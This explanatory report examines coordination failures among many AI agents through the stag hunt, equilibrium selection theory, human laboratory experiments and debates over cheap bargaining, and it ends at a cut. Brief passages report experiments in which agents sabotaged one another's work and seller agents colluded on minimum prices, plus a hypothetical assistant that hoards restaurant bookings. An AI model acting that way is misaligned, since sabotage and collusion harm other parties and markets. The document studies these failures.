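# Coordination failures among large numbers of interacting AI agents

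## Agents, principals and the stag hunt

A coordination failure is an outcome that is worse for everyone involved than one they could have reached by choosing their actions together. Economists and philosophers have long studied such failures among people, firms and states. They now also arise among AI agents, which are software systems that act for people and companies and increasingly interact with one another. Even when each agent does its own job well, the group can produce an outcome that none of the people behind the agents wanted.

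In a hypothetical example, ten freight companies each have an AI agent that books trucks and loading docks. The agents settle bookings tolerably well in free-form messages. A new shared protocol would cost much less to run, but it works only if all ten agents move to it. A company gains 20 if every agent moves, 0 if its agent moves and any other does not, and 12 if its agent stays, whatever the others do. All ten companies would prefer that everyone move. But an agent that is unsure whether the other nine will move has a good reason to stay, and the other nine have the same reason to doubt that it will move. So all ten stay and each company gains 12, though no agent has made an error. The example relies on a real feature of communication protocols. As *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) points out, a protocol is useful only if both parties can use it.

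### Who acts, and for whom

Chan and colleagues reserve the term AI agent for AI systems that can plan and carry out interactions in open-ended environments, such as making phone calls or buying goods online. Current systems do this in a loop in which a language model plans a step, the software around the model carries it out and returns the result, and the model plans again. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for Australia's AI Safety Institute, counts a system as an agent only if it runs in such a loop, which excludes single prompts and fixed workflows. The European Union's AI Act does not define "agent". *AI Agents Under EU Law*, a 2026 analysis of the Act, explains this as a deliberate choice to regulate AI systems by function, so that the law would not need rewriting with every new design.

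*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines a principal as the actor on whose behalf an agent acts, whether a person, a group or something else. Reid and colleagues add that the agent's actions are ultimately attributed to the principal. This is close to an accurate description of current practice, and *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) likewise describes most deployed agents as acting under authority derived from a principal. The first definition is still the safer starting point, because including attribution in the definition settles in advance whether an agent's promise could ever be its own, and people disagree about that.

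Many agents can share one principal, as when a company splits a software project among twenty copies of the same model, or they can have different principals, as with the freight companies. A single principal can rewrite every agent's instructions or put one agent in charge. With many principals, each can change only its own agent, and any wider change needs an agreement, a platform with rules, or a law. Reid and colleagues divide the many-principal case into agents that organisations deploy under common rules and agents that meet on the open internet with no authority over them.

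Deliberate coordination between agents was still rare when Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026. Agents working for different people mostly met by accident, in shared documents, calendars and codebases. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an increase in real-world interaction between agents as imminent. For now, much of the evidence on how groups of agents behave has to come from experiments and theory.

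### The two-player game

The standard model of the freight companies' problem is the stag hunt, which comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality* (1754). Rousseau supposed that early humans acquired a "crude idea of mutual commitments" that extended only as far as their immediate interest. Every man hunting a deer understood that he had to keep his position, but if a hare passed within reach he chased it, and worried little about the companions who lost their prey. Rousseau attributed this to a lack of foresight, since these hunters gave no thought even to the next day.

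In the modern game, the players can be perfectly far-sighted, and the difficulty lies in what each believes about the other. *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001) describes a version in which a hunter can always catch a hare, nobody can catch a stag alone, and a share of a stag is worth more than a hare. The table below shows the payoffs for two players, A and B, using the freight companies' numbers, with A's payoff first in each cell.

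| | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| A hunts stag | 20, 20 | 0, 12 |
| A hunts hare | 12, 0 | 12, 12 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no single player gains by changing only its own. When both hunt stag, a player who switches to hare drops from 20 to 12. When both hunt hare, a player who switches to stag drops from 12 to 0. Both outcomes are therefore equilibria, and the good one needs no policing once the players are there. The other two cells are unstable, since the lone stag hunter would rather have a hare and the hare hunter would rather have joined the hunt. (There is a third equilibrium in which each player randomises, hunting stag with probability 0.6. It is a knife edge: if either player becomes slightly more or less likely to hunt stag, the other has a strict reason to go the same way.)

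If the other player hunts stag with probability p, hunting stag yields 20p on average and hunting hare yields 12 for certain. Stag is therefore worth choosing only if p is at least 0.6. A player who has no idea what the other will do, and so sets p at one half, expects 10 from stag and hunts hare instead.

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten named these two attractions payoff dominance and risk dominance in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988). The payoff-dominant equilibrium, here joint stag hunting, gives every player the highest payoff. The risk-dominant equilibrium is the safer choice for a player unsure what the others will do. To find it in a two-player game, multiply together what each player would lose by being the only one to leave an equilibrium, and pick the equilibrium with the larger product. Van Damme and Carlsson apply this test to stag hunts in *Equilibrium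 selection in stag hunt games* (1993). Each player would lose 8 by leaving the stag equilibrium and 12 by leaving the hare equilibrium, so the products are 64 and 144, and hare is risk-dominant.

If a hare were worth 8 instead of 12, a player would need only 40% confidence that the other would hunt stag, and stag would be both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant. Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026), in *Be Careful Who You Trust*, ran stag hunts among language-model agents with payoffs of 4 for a successful stag, 2 for a hare and 0 for a failed stag. When there are two players and both must join, the break-even probability with these payoffs is exactly one half, so neither equilibrium risk-dominates the other. The game with a hare worth 12 is hard because stag is payoff-dominant but hare is risk-dominant.

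Theorists have not agreed on what rational players should do in that case. Harsanyi and Selten ranked payoff dominance first, though they knew the justification was shaky, and Harsanyi reversed the ranking in 1995. The best argument for hunting stag, which draws on a principle of the economist Thomas Schelling, is that both players know they would agree to hunt stag if they could talk, so they can reach the same conclusion without talking. Van Damme and Carlsson object that this comes close to assuming that the group reasons as one, when the argument should explain how separate individuals would reach that conclusion. They offer a bet as a test of intuition. You win $10,000 if a stranger accepts a similar bet and lose $90,000 if the stranger declines. Accepting is worthwhile only if you are at least 90% sure that the stranger will accept, and van Damme and Carlsson believe many people would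 hesitate even after a conversation. The intuition is weaker if the loss is small enough that 60% confidence would justify accepting. But they can also cite experiments in which human subjects frequently failed to reach the better equilibrium, so it would be unwise to assume that agents will reach it just because it is better for all of them.

The arithmetic changes if one company owns both agents and has built each to maximise the company's total payoff. The company gets 40 if both hunt stag, 24 if both hunt hare, and 12 if they hunt one of each. An agent expects 40p + 12(1 − p) from stag and 12p + 24(1 − p) from hare, so stag is better when p exceeds 0.3. Pooling the payoffs therefore halves the confidence an agent needs and makes stag the risk-dominant choice, even without communication. In practice the owner would probably just tell both agents to hunt stag, a shortcut that separate principals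 don't have.

### Games that resemble it

Stag hunts and prisoner's dilemmas need different remedies, though people often describe any failure to cooperate as a prisoner's dilemma. In Skyrms's version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator 1. A player gets more by defecting whatever the other does, even when certain that the other will cooperate. In the stag hunt, a player who is certain of the other's cooperation does best by cooperating too. Reassurance can therefore solve a stag hunt, whereas a one-off prisoner's dilemma between self-interested players needs a change in the payoffs.

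Repetition can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Skyrms supposes that each round has a 0.6 chance of being followed by another, and that a player either always defects or cooperates until the other defects and then always defects in retaliation. Two retaliators earn 7.5 each in total, and two constant defectors earn 5 each. When the types meet, the defector earns 7 and the retaliator 4. Each player now does best by matching the other's strategy, so the repeated game is a stag hunt. The retaliator's strategy does better only if a player is more than two-thirds sure that the other is also a retaliator. Agents that deal with each other repeatedly may therefore face many stag hunts. However, the argument depends on agents recognising and remembering their partners, and Anthropic observes that today's agents enter a market with no reputation to lose and no colleague who remembers them.

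A congestion game has the opposite structure to a stag hunt. An option gets worse as more players choose it, so the players need to spread out. In one run of an Anthropic experiment with this structure, agents flooded a job queue with 2.4 million requests and got 117 jobs accepted.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues classify the failures of multi-agent systems by the agents' objectives and by whether cooperation between them is desirable. Miscoordination is failure among agents that share a clear objective. To illustrate it, they fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3.5, an older language model, on American driving rules, under which drivers pull to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull to the left. Copies without this fine-tuning failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations. The fine-tuned pair failed in 31 of 40,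 although both models had the same aim and each followed the rules it had learned.

Conflict, in the broad sense used here, is any outcome among agents with partly different goals that could be made better for one agent without making it worse for another. Examples include wars, lawsuits and fishing a shared lake until it is empty. In a small case, Anthropic told three agents to convert the same program into three different programming languages without telling them about each other, and they began sabotaging one another's work. Collusion is cooperation that succeeds when it should not. In Anthropic's pricing experiments, competing sellers with a private channel had agreed on minimum prices by the third round.

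The stag hunt falls between miscoordination and conflict. Strictly, miscoordination requires identical preferences over outcomes. The hunters' preferences differ, because if one of them is to end up with nothing, each would prefer it to be the other. By that definition, two hunters stuck at the hare equilibrium are in conflict. But Hammond and colleagues also apply the term miscoordination to failures where interests largely overlap, such as two self-driving cars that both stand to lose far more from a crash than either could gain by overtaking. The stag hunt fits there, because every hunter ranks the joint stag first and no hunter gains from another's failure. The concern here is with miscoordination and such mixed cases, and much less with price-fixing or war. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as agents get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another,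 but they warn that rising capability could make conflict and collusion worse.

### Commitments, and whose they are

If agents hunt hare because they doubt that others will hunt stag, an obvious remedy is a promise they can rely on. Hammond and colleagues say that an actor makes a commitment when it binds itself to a course of action, so that backing out would be impossible or would leave it significantly worse off. Such a commitment is binding, and it is also credible if the other actors believe that the actor will follow through. A company might hard-code its agent to adopt the new protocol and tell nobody, which would make the commitment binding but not credible. A bluff can be credible without being binding. In the stag hunt, a credible promise raises p, the other player's confidence that the agent making the promise will hunt stag. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 raises the expected value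 of stag from 10 to 14, above the certain 12 from hare. Van Damme and Carlsson note that players do not need binding agreements to reach the efficient outcome, because it is already an equilibrium. A credible commitment, whether made through a contract, a deposit or a program, helps by giving players the confidence to choose stag.

A promise also needs attribution, which means treating an agent's act or promise as that of a particular person or organisation. This partly involves tracing which agents and principals caused an outcome, which is how Reid and colleagues use the word. They warn that in a long chain of agents there may be no single point of failure. Even a perfect log could show exactly which agent sent the message "we will move on Monday" and still leave open whether the freight company owes anything if the move doesn't happen.

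Coordination failures raise two questions. The first is why capable agents end up with results that all of them would have avoided, and whether better agents would fix this or the cause lies in how they interact. The second is who is bound by the commitments that could prevent such results. The technical definition of an agent doesn't settle the second question because, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes, it does not require an agent to be a legal person. The same work reports two models of accountability from Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh. One ties every agent to a legally responsible human. The other gives the agent legal personhood and assets from which a court could order payment. If a freight agent breaks its promise to move, the other nine companies could seek compensation from the responsible human under the first model, or from the agent's own assets under the second.

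## How coordination gets harder as the number of agents grows

In the two-player stag hunt, an agent needs to be 60% confident that the other agent will hunt stag. The freight companies face the same payoffs, but each company's agent needs to be 60% confident that all nine of the others will move, and 60% confidence in each one separately is far too little.

### The stag hunt with many players

Suppose N players each choose to hunt stag or hare, and the stag hunt succeeds if at least M of them hunt stag. A stag hunter gets 20 if the hunt succeeds and 0 if it fails. A hare hunter always gets 12. If M is at least 2, the only equilibria without randomising are everyone hunting stag and everyone hunting hare. In a mixed group, any hare hunter would gain by switching if the hunt is succeeding, and any stag hunter would gain by switching if it is failing.

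A player who hunts stag succeeds if at least M − 1 of the other N − 1 players do the same. Let S be the probability of that. Hunting stag yields 20S on average and hunting hare yields 12, so a player should hunt stag if S is at least 0.6. This threshold is the same whatever the player believes about how the others choose.

Calculating S requires an assumption about those choices. The simplest is that each of the other players joins with the same probability p, independently of the rest. The number who join then follows a binomial distribution, and

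S = Σ C(N−1, k) · p^k · (1−p)^(N−1−k), summed from k = M−1 to k = N−1,

where C(N−1, k) is the number of ways to pick k players out of N − 1. Liu and colleagues use the same formula to analyse their stag hunts among language models. If the hunt needs everyone, as the freight protocol does, M equals N and only the last term of the sum remains. The rule becomes p^(N−1) ≥ 0.6.

| Number of agents, all needed | Confidence needed in each other agent | Chance that all the others join if each is 95% likely to |
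|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | 95% |
| 10 | 0.945 | 63% |
| 100 | 0.995 | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.9995 | practically zero |

The required confidence in each agent approaches certainty as the group grows, because a fixed amount of tolerable doubt is divided among more agents. The doubt allowed per agent is roughly 0.51/(N − 1), so a group ten times as large allows about a tenth as much doubt about each member. If a freight company is 90% sure that each of the other nine will move, the chance that all nine move is only 39%, so its agent should stay.

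Few real projects need every agent to join. Suppose 100 agents share a project that needs 60 of them. For an agent that joins, the project is about 99% likely to succeed if each other agent joins with probability 0.7, but under 4% likely if each joins with probability 0.5. The break-even probability is about 0.60, almost the same as in the two-player game. In a group of ten that needs six, the same change from 0.5 to 0.7 only raises the chance of success from 50% to 90%. With more agents, the share that join stays closer to its average, so the outcome depends almost entirely on whether that average is above or below the threshold. Large groups with a threshold well below unanimity therefore don't always fail, but a modest change in confidence can make the difference between near-certain success and near-certain failure.

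### When agents choose alike

These figures all assume that the agents choose independently, which is doubtful for AI agents because many of them may run on the same model, with similar instructions, and read the same information. In the extreme case, all the agents are copies that always choose alike, so the chance that they all hunt stag is p, however many there are. At p = 0.9, a thousand independent agents would essentially never all hunt stag, while a thousand copies would do so nine times in ten.

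An agent that knew the others were exact copies of itself might go further and reason that they will all pick whatever it picks, so it only has to compare 20 with 12. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound when the agent's choice doesn't cause the others' choices. For an outside observer, the group's chance of success is p either way.

Correlation between agents' choices can also make a group less likely to succeed. Suppose at least 60 of 100 agents must take part, and each does so with probability p. At p = 0.7, independent agents succeed 99% of the time, because up to 40 can decline without causing failure. Copies that all make the same choice succeed only 70% of the time, because if one declines, they all do. At p = 0.5, however, copying raises the chance of success from under 4% to 50%. Perfect correlation makes the chance of success equal to p, so it helps groups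 that would otherwise succeed less often than that and hurts those that would succeed more often.

Real groups will probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose a thousand agents, all of them needed, follow one common choice with probability 0.9 and choose separately otherwise. With p = 0.9, the chance of success is about 0.81, well above 0.6. If they follow the common choice only half the time, the chance falls to 0.45, and hare is the better choice. Finding out how alike AI agents are will take experiments.

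### Why groups settle on the safe option

The formula takes p as given, but economists have found several mechanisms that make players more likely to expect each other to choose hare rather than stag.

One mechanism is occasional error. In *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993) modelled a finite population in which the more successful strategy spreads but players sometimes switch at random. H. Peyton Young published a closely related theory the same year. An equilibrium is stochastically stable if the population spends a substantial share of its time there as errors become extremely rare. Finding it involves counting how many players must err at the same time to push the population out of each equilibrium.

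Suppose 100 agents meet in random pairs to play the 20/0/12 game, and each chooses whatever does best against the current mix of strategies. Hunting stag is the best choice only if at least 60% of the others hunt stag. About 40 simultaneous errors are therefore enough to break up a population of stag hunters, while breaking up a population of hare hunters takes about 60. If each error has probability ε, the chances of these two events shrink roughly as ε^40 and ε^60. As ε falls, escapes from hare become far rarer than escapes from stag, and the population spends nearly all its time hunting hare. In two-player, two-strategy games of this kind, this analysis selects the risk-dominant equilibrium.

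Requiring unanimity makes the asymmetry much worse. Suppose the ten freight agents decide each month by looking at what the others did the month before, and each has a 1% chance of choosing wrongly. When all ten are using the new protocol, a single error sends the others back to free-form messages, which happens in about one month in ten. Switching from free-form messages to the new protocol requires at least nine agents to err in the same month, which has a probability of about 1 in 10^17.

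This theory describes the very long run, which may be too long to matter in practice. In the population of 100 that plays in pairs, a 1% error rate would produce 40 simultaneous errors less than once in 10^50 rounds, so a population that started out hunting stag would in practice keep doing so. Counting errors also assumes that they are about as likely in one state as in the other. If agents are much more careful when they have more to lose, the stag equilibrium could last longer than the count would imply.

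Slight uncertainty about payoffs can also determine which equilibrium players reach, even if they make no errors. In a global game, each player has only its own slightly inaccurate estimate of the payoffs. Carlsson and van Damme (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, proved that when two players each have two strategies, reasoning step by step about what the other could sensibly do leads both to the risk-dominant equilibrium as the inaccuracy shrinks towards zero.

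Suppose the ten freight companies' agents are uncertain about the value of staying with free-form messages, and each has its own estimate of it. An agent whose estimate is above 20 will stay, because staying beats even a successful move. An agent whose estimate is just below 20 would prefer a successful move to staying, but it thinks it quite likely that at least one of the other nine has an estimate above 20 and will stay. One such agent is enough to ruin the move, so this agent stays too. An agent with a slightly lower estimate then has to take into account that agents just below 20 will stay, and the same doubt extends to successively lower estimates.

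The chain stops at a cutoff. An agent whose estimate is exactly at the cutoff expects agents with higher estimates to stay and those with lower ones to move. It doesn't know how its own estimate ranks among the ten, so it considers every rank equally likely. Morris and Shin's survey *Global Games* (2000) calls such beliefs "diffuse". The move succeeds only if the agent's own estimate is the highest, which has a one in ten chance, so moving is worth 20/10 = 2. Agents will therefore move only if they estimate that staying is worth less than 2, far below the actual 12. With two agents the cutoff would be 10, and with a hundred it would be 0.2. Making the estimates more accurate doesn't change these cutoffs, provided some inaccuracy remains.

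When the hunt needs only M of the N agents, the same argument gives a success probability of (N − M + 1)/N at the cutoff. With 100 agents and a threshold of 60, that is 0.41, so agents hunt stag only if a hare is worth less than 8.2. If a hare is worth 12, they hunt stag only if the threshold is about 40 or lower. The cutoff depends much more on the proportion of agents required than on the size of the group, and a fixed proportion gives almost the same cutoff for 1,000 agents as for 100.

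If joint action needs a fixed number of players, a bigger group makes it easier. *Group size as selection device* (De Sinopoli, Ferraris and Meroni, 2026) gives an example in which people decide whether to join an online language-exchange platform. Staying out is worth 0.6, and joining is worth 1 if at least one other person joins. One person in seven always joins, one in seven never does, and the rest are undecided. If the expected number of people is below about 1.07, the undecided stay out. Above about 6.41, they join, because even if every other undecided person stays out, the chance that at least one person who always joins will be there is more than 0.6. Between those values, either outcome is an equilibrium, and the paper shows that a little private uncertainty about the expected size is enough to select one of them.

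The cutoffs depend on the details of the model. van Damme and Carlsson compared several ways of extending risk dominance beyond two players and found that they usually disagree. In the ten-company game, the companies move if the value of staying is no higher than a cutoff, which is 2 in the global game, about 3.5 under Harsanyi and Selten's criterion, and 10 and 0.04 under two other criteria. All four select staying when it is worth 12. For larger classes of games, *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* (2003) proves that vanishing noise still leaves a single outcome, but which one can depend on details of the noise.

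The kind of uncertainty matters too. In another version of the hunt, van Damme and Carlsson supposed that each hunter has a small, independent chance ε of meeting a hare so tempting that it would abandon any stag. Joint stag hunting can survive if (1 − ε)^(N−1) is at least the value of an ordinary hare as a fraction of a stag's, which is 0.6 here. This is the unanimity rule with reliability in place of confidence. Ten agents can tolerate a defection rate of about 5.5% each, a hundred about 0.5% and a thousand about 0.05%. The chain of doubt does not start in this version, because a hunter who meets no tempting hare has no new reason to doubt the others. Van Damme and Carlsson conclude that the right model depends on the situation.

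In evolutionary models, agents imitate successful strategies instead of reasoning about which to choose. Groups of N form at random from a large population, and whichever strategy earns more becomes more common. In the 20/0/12 game with unanimity, the break-even values of p in the table above become tipping points. With groups of ten, a population that starts with 90% stag hunters ends up all hare hunters, and it must start above 94.5% to end up all stag hunters. Pacheco, Santos and colleagues (2008), in *Evolutionary dynamics of collective action in N-person stag hunt dilemmas*, studied a version in which the hunt needs fewer than all N members and the benefit grows as more take part. They found that a very large population could end up with no cooperation, full cooperation or a lasting mixture.

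Pacheco and colleagues also found that selection can reverse direction when the population is about as small as the group. If the population of freight companies is huge and 96% of them are movers, most groups of ten consist entirely of movers, and movers earn more on average than stayers. But if only ten companies exist, they are all in the same group. Whenever some move and others stay, the movers earn 0 and the stayers earn 12, so companies that copy the higher earner will always copy the stayers.

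### Experiments with people

The best-known laboratory test is the minimum-effort game from *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990). Each player privately picks an effort level from 1 to 7. A player's pay rises with the lowest effort anyone in the group picks and falls with the player's own effort. In the version used in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (Weber, 2006), everyone earns $0.90 if all choose 7 and $0.30 if all choose 1, but a player who chooses 7 when somebody else chooses 1 loses $0.30. Every outcome in which all players pick the same number is an equilibrium, so the game is a stag hunt with intermediate options.

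If the only choices were 7 and 1, a player should choose 7 when it is at least 50% likely that everyone else will. That requires 50% confidence in one person in a pair, but about 95% confidence in each of the other 14 people in a group of 15. Larger groups also did worse in experiments by van Huyck and colleagues. In all seven groups of 14 to 16 people, the lowest choice was 1 in every round after the third. Of the 14 pairs who kept the same partner, 12 reached the best equilibrium. Pairs who kept changing partners moved only partway towards it, according to UC San Diego lecture slides on the experiment, so the fixed pairs probably did well because they kept the same partner as well as because they were small.

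Weber collected results from this and four similar studies. The table gives the lowest choice in each group's fifth round.

| Group size | Number of groups | Lowest choice was 7 (best) | Lowest choice was 1 (worst) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 | 5 | 0% | 100% |
| 9 | 2 | 0% | 100% |
| 14–16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

The decline sets in at a small group size, and it doesn't require people in larger groups to be more timid. In Weber's model of the game, first choices come from the same distribution whatever the size of the group, but the lowest of fifteen choices will usually be lower than the lowest of two. Players then adjust towards the lowest choice they have seen, so the group's choices fall over time. Crawford (1991), in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, likewise attributes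 the pattern to strategic uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about what other players will do.

The threshold matters for people as well. In *Viable Nash Equilibria*, Kim, Min and Wooders ran participation games that differed in the number of players, the success threshold and the safe payoff. A measure based on how many players an equilibrium needs captured the effect of the threshold well, but it did not account for other features of the games that also affected whether everyone took part. The threshold alone is therefore not enough to predict what a group will do.

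Weber argued that large firms and communities manage to coordinate, when large groups in laboratories can't, by starting small. In five control sessions, 12 people played the minimum-effort game together from the start, and the minimum effort fell to 1 every time. In the other sessions, only two people played at first, and the rest joined on a schedule that everyone knew, nearly always one at a time. In nine of these sessions, newcomers had seen the minimum from every earlier round, and everyone knew that they had. In the other three, newcomers waited in another room and knew nothing of the group's past.

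Growth with a shared history often worked. Three of the nine groups kept a minimum of 7 all the way up to 12 members, while no group that started at 12 reached a minimum of 7 in any round. Two more held a minimum of at least 3 for two or more rounds at full size. Three others had already fallen to 1 when the twelfth member joined. Growth without a shared history failed every time, and the minimum was 1 by the time the group had eight members. In each of these sessions, at least six of the ten newcomers chose below 7 on their first turn, so the failures weren't caused by a single newcomer.

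There were few sessions, and the differences are only weakly significant when each session counts as one observation (p-values of about 0.07 to 0.1). Still, a minimum of 7 in a group of 12 is hard to dismiss as luck, because the earlier experiments had never produced that minimum in a group larger than three. In a related experiment, Weber let four people each manage a group's growth. All four added members too quickly, and the minimum dropped. Two of them started again, added members more slowly, and reached groups of 12 with minimums of 6 and 7.

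Using this method on the freight companies would be harder than it seems, because Weber's pairs earned the full reward for coordinating, while two freight companies that moved to the new protocol alone would get nothing. The companies could grow a coalition if the protocol already saved money when only two of them used it, or if someone paid the early movers. Weber also points out that his results don't show how to help a large group that is already stuck.

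### Which assumptions may not hold for AI agents

The arithmetic of the threshold rule applies to anything that chooses between a safe payoff and a risky joint one, but whether AI agents choose by that rule has to be tested. Liu and colleagues stress that the classical theories don't establish how language models form expectations. As a partial check, they estimated p from the reports that agents could see in groups of up to five, then compared each agent's choice with the choice given by the formula. The choices matched in 83% of 2,852 decisions, though in only about 62% for one model, Llama-3.1-8B. A match doesn't mean that an agent worked out any probabilities. The instructions also told every agent to help the group reach the best equilibrium, whereas an agent acting for a freight company would have to consider its own company's costs.

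The theories of equilibrium selection rest on assumptions about people or firms that may not hold for AI agents. The chain of doubt in a global game requires players to have private, slightly different estimates of the payoffs. Agents that read identical payoffs from one shared document might have no such differences, though agents with different instructions might read the same document differently. The chain also requires many steps of reasoning about other players' reasoning, and van Damme and Carlsson admit that their hunters are far more rational than Rousseau's. Stochastic stability assumes that errors are rare and independent. If many agents share a model, one bad update could make forty of them err on the same day, so an event that the theory treats as practically impossible would become a routine risk. Agents can also play as many rounds in an hour as companies would in years, so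 outcomes that matter only in the long run for people could arrive quickly.

The players in the minimum-effort experiments described here had to coordinate without talking. AI agents can usually exchange messages, and their principals can back those messages with deposits or contracts. But Weber notes that large groups of people still found coordination difficult when they could communicate, so messages alone may not be enough. Access to a group's history may be a greater advantage for agents. A newcomer can read the group's entire record before its first move with almost no effort, if someone keeps the record and grants access. In Weber's successful sessions, though, the existing members also knew that the newcomers had seen the record. Without that knowledge, a group of agents has no new reason to be confident in a newcomer, even if reading the record has made the newcomer more confident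 in the group.

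## Two views of coordination failure: built into the interaction, or solvable by better agents

The freight companies' problem can arise even when every agent does its job well, and researchers disagree about whether better agents would solve problems like it. On the structural view, coordination failure comes from the way agents interact, so improving each agent separately will not remove it. Hammond and colleagues and Anthropic's Frontier Red Team hold versions of this view. On the bargaining view, the failures come from the costs of talking, negotiating and organising, which capable agents can bring close to zero. Séb Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025) makes the most ambitious case for this view. Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind, also advised on several sections of the report by Hammond and colleagues, so the two sides are not hostile to each other.

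### The structural argument

Hammond and colleagues call an AI system aligned if it acts according to its principal's values and preferences. They argue that agents can be capable, aligned and almost identical in their objectives, and still produce a disastrous outcome together. Anthropic concluded from its experiments that making individual agents more intelligent or better aligned doesn't naturally lead them to coordinate.

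Part of the reason is that cooperative problems often have several good solutions that are incompatible with each other. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player can work out alone an equilibrium strategy that guarantees a certain payoff whatever the opponent does. A developer can therefore build a strong poker agent without knowing whom it will play. Cooperative problems offer no such guarantee, because how well a strategy works depends on what the others do. For example, driving on either side of the road is safe if everyone uses the same side, but a driver who has mastered one convention is dangerous among drivers who follow the other.

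The driving experiment by Hammond and colleagues isolates this problem. One model described each road scene in writing, and two copies of GPT-3.5 each read the description and chose an action, such as moving to the right lane. When one copy had been trained on American driving rules and the other on Indian rules, the pair blocked an emergency vehicle about fifteen times as often as a pair without that training. GPT-3.5 is now obsolete, so the failure rates are weak evidence about current models.

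People who work together learn each other's habits, but agents from different developers may have to cooperate the first time they meet, which researchers call zero-shot coordination. Even repeated meetings may teach them little, because it is hard to tell whose action caused a result when many agents act at once. For example, a freight agent whose move earned nothing may not know which of the other nine agents stayed, or why.

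Principals also want different things, so agents that serve them loyally can conflict. Hammond and colleagues imagine an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town and later cancels all but one. This serves its user well but leaves everyone else worse off, and a more capable assistant would do it faster.

A failure can also happen too fast for people to correct it. On May 6, 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes while automated traders reacted to one another. Later research found that high-frequency trading algorithms contributed to this "flash crash" but did not cause it. A trading firm that slowed its algorithm to human speed would lose business to its rivals, so no firm has much reason to slow down alone.

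Finally, agents lack the institutions that help people cooperate. Anthropic points out that reputation discourages manipulation, and that courts give less weight to testimony from interested parties while protecting a lone witness. These institutions change what people gain from honesty and deceit, without making anyone a better judge of the truth. Anyone running an agent can copy or repurpose it, so it is unclear what a reputation would attach to. Habits that serve human organisations may not carry over to agents either. People hold long meetings before they start work, but an agent spends about as much effort explaining a task as doing it.

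### The argument from cheap bargaining and central coordination

The bargaining view builds on the economist Ronald Coase's argument that if bargaining were cheap, a polluter and a neighbour could strike a deal that left both better off, without a regulator. In practice, finding the affected people, agreeing terms and enforcing them costs too much. Krier expects personal AI agents to remove most of that cost. Your agent could quote a price for driving a diesel truck down your street, and the truck's agent would pay it or take another route. Today a factory that wants to increase its emissions can often ignore 10,000 residents because organising them is so expensive, but their agents could form a coalition almost instantly and name a single price.

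Krier also describes agents as a built-in coordination device. They can base their actions on shared signals and contracts instead of guessing what others will do. Game theorists call the result a correlated equilibrium. The usual example is a traffic light, which each driver does best by obeying as long as the others do. For the freight companies, the signal could be an instruction for every agent to switch protocols at midnight on Sunday.

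Hammond and colleagues concede the point for agents that share a goal and can communicate. One agent can announce what it will do and the others can follow, since none of them has a reason to lie or deviate. In the driving experiment, "I'm pulling left" would have been enough. Hammond and colleagues therefore direct research towards cases where communication is too slow, too complex or ruled out by privacy. Agents also have to notice that they need to coordinate, which may not be obvious in an unfamiliar situation.

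Economists have made a more measured version of the case. In *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025), Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues note that running an agent takes only computing power, so it can conduct many negotiations at once and start them months early. Agents could also make better market designs practical. In deferred acceptance, a matching method from 1962, one side makes offers and the other provisionally holds the best one received. This leaves no two participants who prefer each other to the partners they got. Participants must rank their options, which is exhausting when there are thousands, but an agent could infer much of the ranking from its user's behaviour. The British public research funder ARIA is putting money into the idea, and in its programme thesis Obadia (2026) writes that AI is "collapsing" the costs of coordination. The research organisation Forethought also expects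 near-term AI to make it much easier for groups to coordinate and find deals that benefit everyone.

A coordinator could help the freight companies even more than cheap talk. The companies could let one agent choose the protocol for everyone who signs up, on the condition that it moves all ten companies if they all sign and otherwise moves nobody. A company that signs gets 20 if the other nine also sign and 12 otherwise, while a company that refuses always gets 12. If signing costs nothing, a company can't lose by signing, however little it trusts the others, so it no longer needs to be 60% confident that everyone else will move.

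Another remedy is a better protocol for agents that stay separate. In *Levels of Agentic Coordination*, an MIT Media Lab article, Chopra (2025) imagines two million agents that all try to buy concert tickets the moment they go on sale. Every agent has the same sensible plan, and the site crashes. Chopra agrees with the structural view that smarter individual agents won't solve this, but thinks agents could spread out if they received early signals of what the others were about to do.

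Chopra, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Ripple Effect Protocol*, built a system of this kind. Each agent tells its neighbours its decision and how that decision would change if conditions changed, such as "if demand increases by 10%, increase order by 15 units". The protocol combines these statements into shared figures, such as a target inventory, which guide the next round. One test used the Beer Game, a simulated supply chain in which each firm sees only its own stock and its neighbour's orders, so small changes in demand grow as they pass up the chain. When demand doubled, agents that exchanged orders and free-form explanations had costs of $7,300, and their orders took more than ten rounds to settle. With the protocol, costs were $4,251 and orders settled in three or four rounds.

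Both groups ran on the same model, so the improvement came from what the agents told one another, not from greater capability. Chopra and colleagues report gains of 41–100% across three games. But the groups had at most 20 agents, each set-up had three to five trials, and the model, Claude 3 Haiku, dates from early 2024.

### Where bargaining needs more than talk

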